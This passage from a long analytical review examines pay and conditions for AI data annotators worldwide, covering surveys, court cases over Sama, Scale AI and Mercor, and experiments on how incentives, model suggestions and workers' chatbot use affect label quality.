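Three unpaid hours of waiting a week would bring this worker below Missouri's minimum wage, which was $13.75 an hour at the time, and 31 would bring the worker down to the federal minimum. The calculation is only an illustration, because the person with the median wage may not work the median hours. The same problem affects the annual income of $22,620 that AWU-CWA and TechEquity calculate by multiplying the two medians by 52 weeks.

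Tests to qualify for work were also unpaid for 53% of respondents. Training was unpaid for 56% of independent contractors, but for only 10% of full-time employees. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Someone on $14 an hour who takes ten minutes over such a task effectively earns $7 an hour for it. Contractors reported a median wage of about $20.50, based on just 21 people. This was higher than the median for the whole sample, but contractors' training is more often unpaid, which lowers their effective wage, and they have no legal right to a minimum wage.

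Of the 22 respondents who had ever calculated their effective wage, 16 (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are probably the most likely to do this calculation.

Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. Its headline figure is that 86% of respondents worry about meeting their financial responsibilities, but the shares who worry "often" (63%) and "sometimes" (26%) add up to 89%. Contractors are 23% of respondents in one passage and 19% in another. The report also describes the 31% who had been through a suspension as "nearly a quarter". Differences in how many people answered each question could explain some of this. The discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

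How respondents were recruited matters more. A union reaches its members and their contacts most easily, and people with a grievance have more reason to fill in its questionnaire. This probably raises the shares who report stress, poor training or unfair suspensions. It should affect reported wages less, since many of these workers are on fixed rates, but it can still affect which workers' wages are counted. The union organises workers on Google projects, and Google's search raters had won a promise of $15 an hour by the end of 2023. A median of exactly $15 may therefore reflect pay on a few big Google contracts more than pay across American data work. The survey could also understate poor conditions, because some of the worst-treated workers may have left the industry or feared breaking a confidentiality agreement.

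### Kenya, Egypt and Latin America

WageIndicator, an organisation that collects wage data, and the Data Labelers Association, which has about 1,100 members, ran a voluntary, anonymous survey in Kenya in 2026, while more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs after Meta ended its contract with Sama. They received 57 complete responses. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for hours worked, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, though the legal minimum does not cover their work.

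Far fewer earned WageIndicator's Living Tariff, which covers the cost of living plus expenses that self-employed people have to meet themselves, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. About two in ten men reached it and no women did. The minimum wage is so low that workers can earn it and still fall short of the Living Tariff. A vendor that guarantees the local minimum wage, as several do, would be promising most of these workers roughly what they already get.

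Men earned an average of 26,107 Kenyan shillings (about $200) in the month before the survey, and women earned 21,850. Unlike the comparison with the minimum wage, these averages aren't adjusted for hours, so they can't show whether women get less for the same work. A few men worked very long hours, up to 229 paid hours in the month, and women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future, which WageIndicator suggests may partly reflect the layoffs.

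The Egyptian survey was much larger and had no union backing. *Data Work in Egypt* reports that DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, received 639 complete responses after posting its questionnaire as a paid task on Microworkers and Clickworker in 2024. Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, well under half of Egypt's minimum wage for full-time work, but they worked only 12.3 hours a week on average. Their average hourly pay was $1.22, above the $1.01 that DiPLab gives as the national average.

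Nearly half of the respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and a few high earners pull the average up. Earnings varied so much over three months that DiPLab's "extreme volatility" group was its largest. Three-quarters said they relied on platforms to pay their bills. One described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release money earned on Microsoft's platform UHRS. To get their pay into Egypt at all, 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates.

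DiPLab also concludes that hourly rates have "remained frozen" since an International Labour Organization survey published in 2018, which found an average of $4.43. DiPLab's figure for Egypt is much lower, but the older survey covered 75 countries, so comparing the two doesn't show whether pay in Egypt stayed the same or fell.

Recruiting through a paid task reaches people who would not answer a union's questionnaire, but it misses anyone whose account the platform has suspended and people who work only for outsourcing firms. It can also influence the results. UHRS was the platform that the most respondents had used, but DiPLab recruited through Clickworker, one of the vendors that give workers access to UHRS, which may have raised the share of respondents who had used it.

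For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025, asking participants to pass the questionnaire on to others. Mushro, who is affiliated with a university and the data vendor Sapien AI, argues that women carry a triple burden of unpaid care, insecure income and unpredictable platform work. The women's most common complaints were low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by too little work. Half of all respondents said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently, which is striking if it holds up. The paper gives no wages or hours that would allow a comparison with other countries.

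Mushro reports that 68.8% of respondents were women. That percentage isn't possible if all 30 participants answered, but it matches 11 out of 16, so some may have skipped the question. The share also depends on where she recruited. Nearly everyone who came through Mechanical Turk and the survey platform Qualtrics was a man, so most of the women must have come through informal groups on WhatsApp and Signal. In DiPLab's sample, 76% were men. National differences may explain part of that contrast, but these surveys can't separate them from the effects of recruitment. Mushro's survey is better evidence of how caring duties can push women into this work than of how many women do it.

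### Fairwork's platform scores

Fairwork, the project that rates digital platforms, uses surveys to check whether a platform's policies meet basic standards, not to estimate the average wage. It scores platforms on five principles (pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation), each worth two points, and a platform can get the second point only if it has earned the first. On pay, the first point requires payment on time for all completed work, and the second requires at least the local minimum wage.

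Fairwork's *Cloudwork Ratings* (2025) scored 16 platforms and included responses from 776 workers in 100 countries. Three platforms received the highest score, 8, but they mainly offer freelance services or translation. The platforms that data workers often mention in other studies scored lower. The 2023 scores come from the Oxford Internet Institute, where the project is partly based.

| Platform | 2023 | 2025 |
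|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | 5 |
| Appen | 3 | 3 |
| Remotasks | 1 | 2 |
| Clickworker | 1 | 1 |
| Upwork | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | 0 |
| Microworkers | 0 | 0 |

None of these seven got the minimum wage point in 2025. Fairwork revised its standards in 2024, so small changes between the two columns may not mean much. Later in 2025, it published a separate assessment of Appen under its principles for AI supply chains.

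Fairwork awards a point only when it has clear evidence, so a zero can mean either bad conditions or that the platform provided no proof. This favours companies that cooperate. The score of Elharefa, an Egyptian freelancing platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it made 14 changes to its terms of service. Those changes may well help workers, but the higher score reflects new rules and is little evidence that anyone's income has risen. Some changes do affect the effective wage directly. Appen, for example, reduced the number of unpaid assessments that people have to complete before they get work.

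### Flexibility and its price

Workers who describe low pay and long waits often want to keep the job. American respondents valued working from home at hours they chose, and Egyptian respondents named working from home as an important motive, after the need for money. For some people, the alternative may be no job. In the American survey, 34% of respondents had a disability. One contractor moved to online work after catching COVID three times at a campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania who couldn't afford childcare rated content while her daughter played and napped.

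These accounts don't prove that the conditions are acceptable, because the surveys reach mostly people who have stayed, and those for whom the flexibility wasn't worth it are likely to have left. Only three of the 42 respondents who answered a question about disability accommodations had one, so working from home doesn't mean that an employer has adapted the job to a worker's needs. Many also dealt with violent or otherwise disturbing material, yet 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

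Workers have less flexibility when there are too many of them for the available tasks. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, described leaving the computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. when well-paid work appeared. Mushro calls this the "flexibility paradox", in which people are free to choose their hours but have to keep watching the screen in case there is work.

Paying people to wait would ease this, though they might lose some freedom. A vendor that pays for idle time has a reason to hire fewer people or fix their shifts, which could exclude someone who can only work between medical appointments. Remote work doesn't depend on unpaid waiting, however, since some respondents already get paid when tasks run out. In 2024, Accenture contractors who work on Google's help services won a union contract that guarantees fully remote work while also banning software that monitors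 keystrokes and providing six weeks' severance pay after a layoff.

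## Interviews, fieldwork and court cases about data work

Interviews, fieldwork and court cases can uncover things that survey designers didn't think to ask about. They can also cover one worker or one project from start to finish. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a practice exists and to explain how it works, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

The Guardian interviewed ten people who had signed up for Outlier, and seven said that browsing Facebook and Instagram profiles was a routine part of the work, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026). They said quotas forced them to search further once the easy sources ran out. Ten interviews are too few to show how common the task was, but seven people probably wouldn't have described it if Outlier had never assigned it.

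### A family's best month

Julian Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he chose to study Venezuela after a colleague noticed around 2019 that data-work platforms were getting many visits from there. Heavy traffic from countries with large outsourcing industries was expected, but nobody knew why so much came from Venezuela. The pandemic then forced Posada to collect his data remotely.

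His book *Platform Extractivism* (2026) opens with María, an administrative technician, and Rogelio, a computer science teacher. They had moved to Colombia, lost their livelihoods there when the pandemic began, and returned to Venezuela with no income. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on Hive, a data-work platform, and earned 18 cents using an old computer that the government had given to schoolchildren. The rest of the family joined in. The children labelled roads, María labelled supermarket products, and Rogelio labelled warehouse items.

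In December 2020 the family made $20 in a day, their record, after finding a task called "Beast Mode", which involved marking objects in people's apartments. By early 2021, the task had gone and Remotasks had ended its hourly wage programme. The family's earnings on Hive no longer reached the $5 a week they needed to withdraw any money. When Posada interviewed them that summer, they were grateful for what they had earned but could no longer earn enough to live on.

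A survey would have found the family doing fairly well in December and poorly in March. In either month it would probably have missed the children's work, since few parents will report a 13-year-old's job on a form. The family could describe how their tasks disappeared but could not explain why. Hive's client may have had enough data, or found someone cheaper.

### Who decides what a label means

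Wage surveys also rarely capture the instructions that data workers receive. Milagros Miceli and Posada studied these in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's word for a combination of language, practices and objects that maintains a relation of power. Miceli and Posada first looked for assumptions in the documents. They then asked annotators, managers and the people who write instructions how the work was done, and examined the interfaces and performance measures that workers had to use.

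They concluded that instructions carry the client's view of the world into the data, and that workers follow them because they need the money. Suppose a task offers the categories "shop" and "home", and a photograph shows a woman selling food from her front window. The annotator may know what this is, but the interface has no category for it. If the annotator can lose the payment for an answer that differs from the client's, she has good reason to guess what the client would say. Her label will then agree with other annotators' labels partly because they are all guessing the client's answer.

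This is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between annotators as a sign of accuracy, though more so for some tasks than others. A developer that wants every stop sign marked the same way needs strict rules, and few annotators disagree about what counts as one. Miceli and Posada's argument is much stronger when the categories concern race, gender or offensive speech. Their interviews can explain why a worker defers to the client, but measuring how much this changes the labels would take an experiment.

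### Do platforms depend on economic crisis?

"The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America" (2021), one of the two papers that SoLaR's organisers cite on crowdwork, is a short piece from Posada's doctoral research. "Coloniality" is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for power relations that outlasted colonial rule. Posada argues that data work repeats an old division of labour, with clients in rich countries and workers in poorer ones. He also argues that the platforms' design limits workers' control over what they produce, and that ideas from the rich countries help justify the arrangement. In the book he adds extractivism, a term Latin American critics apply to economies that export raw materials while most of the profit goes elsewhere.

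jboy's *Family Units* quotes a magazine essay in which Posada wrote that Venezuela's political and economic crisis, the pandemic and remote schooling had "turned out to be productive for data annotation platforms", their clients and their investors. There is good evidence that this happened in Venezuela. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who joined Appen as a temporary side job while she was a student hoping to work in the oil industry. Rojas reports that years later, in Colombia, she was working for five platforms for 5 to 25 cents a task.

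It is harder to show that platforms *depend* on crises. Venezuela also had well-educated people, home internet connections and, in this family's case, a free computer. Many countries in crisis have few of these. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) compares Venezuela with Argentina and Brazil and finds that data work is closely linked to a long-standing informal economy in all three. Argentinians, for instance, have to use unofficial exchange rates to benefit from being paid in foreign currency. That suggests chronic insecurity matters at least as much as sudden collapse. The comparison also complicates the colonial argument, because some Venezuelan data work goes to Russia instead of the United States or Europe.

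Platforms have also left countries where people were still desperate for work. Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. The fastest-growing part of the business now recruits doctors and lawyers in rich countries. Many of these professionals may have had a crisis of their own, such as a layoff, but if "crisis" covers anyone who is short of money, Posada's claim is only that people take insecure work when they need income. Researchers could test the claim better by comparing sign-ups across many countries before and after their currencies collapsed, but they would need the platforms' records.

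### Research by workers and for lawsuits

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, data workers choose the research questions, whereas academics choose them in most of these studies. Fifteen workers, in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany, investigated their own workplaces and published the results as essays, podcasts, comics and films. The project is named after a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880.

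A worker who interviews former colleagues already knows the jargon, the managers and the tricks people use to meet a quota, and colleagues may tell them things they would hide from a professor. But such a researcher tends to know people with similar experiences, so the inquiry is best read as testimony from people with direct knowledge of the work.

DiPLab borrowed from this model when it studied the AI-training platform Outlier in the European Union. In *AI Workers' rights litigation*, Le Bonniec and Casilli describe a plan to conduct 30 interviews across 12 countries, collect more than 50 internal training documents, and include two of the platform's workers as co-researchers. Engineers from Reversing.Works would then check what personal data the platform collected, and lawyers would use the results in court. The study's report, published in October 2026, covers the 35 workers who shared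 their network traffic.

Most of the workers were under 30 and nearly all had a degree. They earned an average of €1,214 a month on Outlier, La Nación reports, and many got at least 70% of their income from it. Some made more than €4,000 and others barely €100. Thomas Le Bonniec, who led the study, said that "you work when the platform wants you to" (The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*). According to his interviewees, Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows about seven minutes per task without any sleep.

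A study designed to support lawsuits is likely to focus on violations and include less about what workers like, but that doesn't make its measurements wrong. Another engineer could repeat the traffic analysis to check for mistakes, which is harder to do with an anonymous interview.

### Sama, OpenAI and Meta in Kenya

The best-known case in this field rests on documents as well as interviews. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo of Time magazine reported on three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, that OpenAI had signed with Sama in late 2021. Sama's employees in Nairobi labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI confirmed that their work had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it built into ChatGPT.

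The contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, while payslips showed that workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs, and that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said it was 70. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

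The documents are strong evidence of the gap between the price and the wages, but they don't show how much of it was profit. Resolving the disagreement over workload depends on whose account one believes. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. This followed a separate project in which Sama collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication for the illegal images. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs.

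Later lawsuits in Kenya mostly concerned Meta, for which Sama moderated Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in 2022, claiming that he had been exploited and that Sama had dismissed him for organising a union. In 2023, 184 moderators sued over losing their jobs when Meta moved the work to another contractor. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2024 and allowed the cases to continue, but did not decide whether Meta had wronged the moderators.

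The moderators' lawyers also filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. The reports are serious evidence about those people, but they can't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, because people who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit. The OpenAI project itself led four former workers to petition Kenya's parliament for an investigation.

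Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles* notes that Kenyan annotators were in the news again in March 2026, over claims that they had watched videos filmed by Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, including intimate ones. Meta ended its contract with Sama the same year, and more than 1,000 layoffs followed. The timing alone doesn't show why Meta ended the contract, but the layoffs suggest a risk for campaigners. If they persuade a client to leave a bad supplier, workers can lose the income the campaign was meant to improve.

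Campaigners have since tried to hold a parent company responsible for conditions in Kenya. In September 2026, a French union, Kenya's Data Labelers Association and The Oversight Lab gave the outsourcing company Teleperformance three months to revise the plan required by France's duty of vigilance law, according to Alliancy's *Teleperformance mis en demeure*. If it doesn't, the groups can go to court in Paris. Moderators in Nairobi told the groups they had an average of 45 to 60 seconds to judge a post. Teleperformance says it provides psychologists, but several employees said productivity targets made it hard to leave their desks to see one.

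Kenyan workers on Remotasks are in a separate dispute with Scale AI. They say the platform cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Scale told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. In other statements reported by Infobae, Scale attributed the closure to "enhanced security protocols" and said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never got the notice because of "operational errors". Whether Scale still owes anyone money is unresolved.

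### Professionals on short projects

Scale AI, Mercor and similar vendors now compete to recruit people with degrees. In early 2024, a New York journalist received recruiting messages from Outlier that offered $21 an hour, then $40, then $25, according to Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary*.

Workers can find it equally hard to predict what the advertised rate covers. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a mathematics student, R, who signed up to Outlier at $50 an hour. Half the tasks he received were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. When he wrote a question himself, he got nothing if the model solved it too quickly. If he worked ten hours, split evenly between writing and reviewing, and spent one of the writing hours on questions that turned out to be too easy, he would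 earn four hours at $50 and five at $25. That comes to $325, or $32.50 an hour, before counting the three hours of unpaid training and webinars at the start.

Some professionals earn well from data work. According to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, makes as much from 20 hours a week on Mercor as from 40 hours at her main job. She also has the salary from that job to fall back on. Katya, the former journalist whose first Mercor project stopped after two days, had been saving for the deposit on an apartment. A few days after the project stopped, on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered her another one, with an induction due to begin 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep, 凤凰网 reports.

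Katya's account comes from an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who spoke to more than 30 workers. Almost all of them told him that demands had risen while time limits and pay had fallen. A designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until the project closed. Days later, the same work came back under a different name at $16. Business Insider found that in November 2025 Mercor ended a Meta project called Musen, citing "project scope changes", and offered similar work at lower pay to some of the thousands of contractors it had dropped. The designer may have been on that project, so these could be two reports of one event.

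Victoria, the communications specialist who spoke to bianet, said the client changed the rules partway through a project. It sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and paid nothing for tasks that ran over, while the number of workers tripled. She believes the aim was to make people compete so that no task sat idle. Her account is good evidence of the new rules, but she had no access to the client's reasoning and was guessing about the motive.

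In September 2025, GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who worked on Google's Gemini, after several of them had objected to pay differences and working conditions. One of the dismissed workers, Andrew Lauzon, told AFP that the company wanted "docile annotators". GlobalLogic declined to comment. The order of events fits his explanation, but it also fits planned staff cuts, and only internal records could settle the matter.

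Secrecy clauses make accounts like these harder to check. Fuentes said that one platform failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but she couldn't name it because of the agreement she had signed. Without the company's name, a reporter can't ask for its side. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), based on consultations in Africa and Asia, found that such agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy. The agreements probably also skew the published evidence towards people who have already left or are willing to take a risk.

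### Screen monitoring and the noyb complaints

Mercor told Katya to install monitoring software before she started. Outlier workers told the Guardian that the program Hubstaff took screenshots to check which sites they visited. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) reports that terms Outlier published in August 2026 allow the company to capture the screen about once a minute on certain projects, and sometimes to record video. The terms warn that the images may include private messages. A vendor that pays by the hour has some reason to check that people are working, and clients worry about leaks, but many of these workers are monitored at home on their own computers.

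DiPLab and Reversing.Works found other kinds of tracking in Outlier's network traffic. A tool called FullStory logged clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements in enough detail to replay a work session almost like a film. Outlier also sent workers to an identity-checking company, Persona, which scanned their faces. One worker said she had been scanned seven or eight times in two years, and that nobody had explained what happened to the scans.

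These findings led the privacy group noyb to file five legal complaints on 27 October 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. Noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers followed workers on the site, that some sent identifying details to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and that the repeated face checks broke European rules on biometric data. It also says that four workers asked for copies of their data and got no proper answer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, normally gives a company one month to reply. Noyb wants regulators to impose fines and examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

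Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It says workers know about and consent to its practices, that it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people correctly, and that it doesn't sell workers' data. A spokesperson added, in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, that workers choose to join the projects with screen recording and switch on the tool themselves.

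Much may depend on what counts as consent. Under the GDPR, people must be able to refuse without being harmed for it, and regulators generally doubt that workers can do so when they would lose the job by refusing. Scale could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. That argument is plausible for an identity check when someone joins, but it seems much weaker as a reason to tell TikTok which page a worker is looking at.

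Simone Robutti of Reversing.Works told La Nación that FullStory could in theory match a worker's activity on Outlier with their activity on other sites, but that his group could not prove that it did. Social Mag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d'Outlier* points out that the traffic logs cover particular sessions, not every account. The regulators had announced no penalties when noyb filed, and a complaint is only a request that they investigate.

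### The American lawsuits

Two cases in the United States concern whether data workers are independent contractors. In McKinney v. Scale AI, which began in December 2024, a former worker alleged that Scale had classified people as contractors who should have been employees. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent trade of the same kind. Time limits and compulsory monitoring would be evidence of control. A firm that sells training data might also struggle to show that producing it lies outside its usual business.

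The two sides settled, so no court has applied this test to Scale. Scale AI and one of its subsidiaries, along with the hiring firm HireArt and several executives, agreed to pay $12.5 million to end claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were contractors. Up to about $4.2 million can go to the workers' lawyers, which would leave roughly $8.3 million before other costs. The judge gave preliminary approval and set a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but had not issued a decision by 17 November.

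The size of a settlement is weak evidence of what a company did. Scale evidently thought the workers' claim was worth paying to end, but it may have paid because it expected to lose, or because a trial would have cost more and risked a ruling that changed its whole business.

White v. Mercor, in Texas, is at an earlier stage. The workers allege that Mercor set their rates, controlled their hours, watched their screens with a program called Insightful and deducted hours before paying them, while treating them as contractors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are customers of Mercor but not defendants. Mercor asked the court to send each worker's claim to private arbitration. On 12 November the judge ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but the text of the ruling was still unpublished four days later. If the claims go to arbitration, the records of what Insightful captured and which hours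 Mercor deducted may never become public.

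## Experiments on how annotation conditions change the data

Researchers usually measure how pay, instructions or help from a model affect labels by giving the same items to annotators working under different conditions and comparing the results. The effect on a model trained on those labels depends on whether the errors are random or lean in one direction.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A, but mistakes flip a share e of all comparisons, whichever answer the annotator preferred. A vote for A then comes either from someone who prefers A and records it correctly, or from someone who prefers B and records A by mistake:

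observed rate = p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e = (1 - 2e)p + e

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.20, the observed rate is 0.68, and the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.386 to 0.754. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a smaller margin than it should. Collecting more comparisons won't return the observed rate to 0.80. A developer that knows e can recover the true rate, since (0.68 - 0.20)/0.60 = 0.80, but it needs nearly four times as many comparisons to be as precise as it would be with clean data.

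Random label flips leave an even split even, so they can't create a preference that nobody has. They can still distort what a model learns if some qualities are harder to judge than others. Suppose that, when nothing else differs, annotators prefer the more accurate answer 80% of the time and the friendlier answer 70% of the time. Checking facts takes effort, so they flip 20% of the comparisons about accuracy and none of those about friendliness. In log-odds, the reward gap for accuracy drops from 1.386 to 0.754, while the gap for friendliness stays at 0.847. If the reward model adds the two together, it will score a friendly wrong answer above a curt correct one, although the annotators care more about accuracy.

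Systematic error shifts the preference rate that the data estimate. If people are evenly split between A and B, but a fifth of the comparisons come from annotators whose conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the observed rate of choosing A is 0.53 instead of 0.50. Collecting more data in the same way makes the developer more confident in 0.53 without correcting the error.

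Some annotators give bad labels deliberately. One contractor who had trained models for several companies admitted to choosing answers at random or purposely picking the worst, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Random choices go against the annotator's own preference half the time, so an annotator would have to choose at random in 40% of comparisons to produce a 20% error rate. Deliberately picking the worse answer in 20% of comparisons would produce the same rate.

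### Pay and bonuses

Experiments provide only weak evidence that better pay produces better labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier results as mixed. Some researchers found that paying for performance increased workers' engagement and others found no effect, while higher fixed payments did not consistently improve labels.

Beck and colleagues then ran their own trial with 2,784 American workers on Prolific. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure an AI system had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone earned £1.95, and a random half could earn another £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

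The incentive was very small. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect about 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the basic payment. Many may also have been doing their best already. Workers caught 82% of suggestions with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules explained in the instructions. A bonus can make workers recheck the digits, but it won't help much if they have misunderstood the rules.

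The trial also can't show whether paying badly for months would drive away a vendor's experienced annotators or push those who stay to rush. Beck and colleagues recruited everyone on the same terms before offering half of them a bonus, so the bonus could not affect who took the job. The effect of pay on recruitment may well be the more important one for a company that wants doctors to check medical answers.

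### Suggestions from a model

Developers and researchers often save money by having a model propose labels and asking people to check them. Beck and colleagues tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Half of their annotators had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the other half only had to reject it. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the annotators' characteristics and time on the task.

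Annotators who distrusted AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. The researchers measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, but only 1,230 of the annotators took it. Attitudes also can't be assigned at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that make them more careful.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task where annotators can reasonably disagree, unlike the emissions figures, which people can look up in a table. In every condition, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the pandemic, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some annotators worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen.

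| Result | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts with the label "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 scores and the count of excerpts compare people working alone with people who saw the plain list. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the people who produced the answer key had seen its labels. The researchers found nearly the same increase with Meta's Llama 3.1, from 0.44 to 0.79. Testing a model against labels that people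 produced by reviewing the model's own labels will therefore overstate its performance.

The annotators with suggestions weren't faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and failed basic comprehension checks no more often than the others. Some suggestions may have pointed out labels that annotators had missed. Without an independent set of correct labels, it isn't possible to tell whether the data got better or worse. The experiment does show that five people who have read the same suggestion no longer give five independent opinions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct.

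One remedy is to hide the model's suggestion until the person has decided. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study that labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, did this and then had an expert review the cases where the two disagreed. The model caught clues that people had overlooked, such as an Italian's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests that the speaker may be vegetarian. But an expert who concentrates on disagreements will tend to miss mistakes that the person and the model share.

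### Workers who use chatbots

Annotators can also use a model without being asked to. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. It flagged between 33% and 46% of the new summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. This well-known range comes from only 46 summaries, and with margins of error, the two estimates span 20% to 61%.

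A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third used a model. They randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine conditions. Asking workers directly not to use a model and showing them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Confessions were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught through strong clues, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's interface, admitted using a model.

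The machine-written summaries retained more of the important keywords than the human ones, but they were more alike. That may not matter to a client who just wants a good summary, but a client studying how people summarise doesn't get the data they paid for.

By summer 2025, the choice of platform had become very important. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on each of two platforms, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged anyone who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it, and this included 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person or part of a coordinated group. The gap between platforms is too large for chance to explain, even with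 such small samples. But the researchers couldn't be certain who had used a model, and the results don't measure how many real people use chatbots.

Xu and Malkin also asked respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other respondents. Requests not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where the researchers flagged nobody who had been asked. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies.

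Researchers who hire crowdworkers may not notice when workers submit model-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing such answers. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them.

None of these studies measured preference comparisons, but some testimony suggests that workers use chatbots for this task too. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. According to IBTimes Australia, one worker said people did it "all the time". Under internal guidelines, reviewers were supposed to look for an overall pattern, such as repetitive phrasing and very fast work, rather than rely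 on AI detectors. Mercor said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

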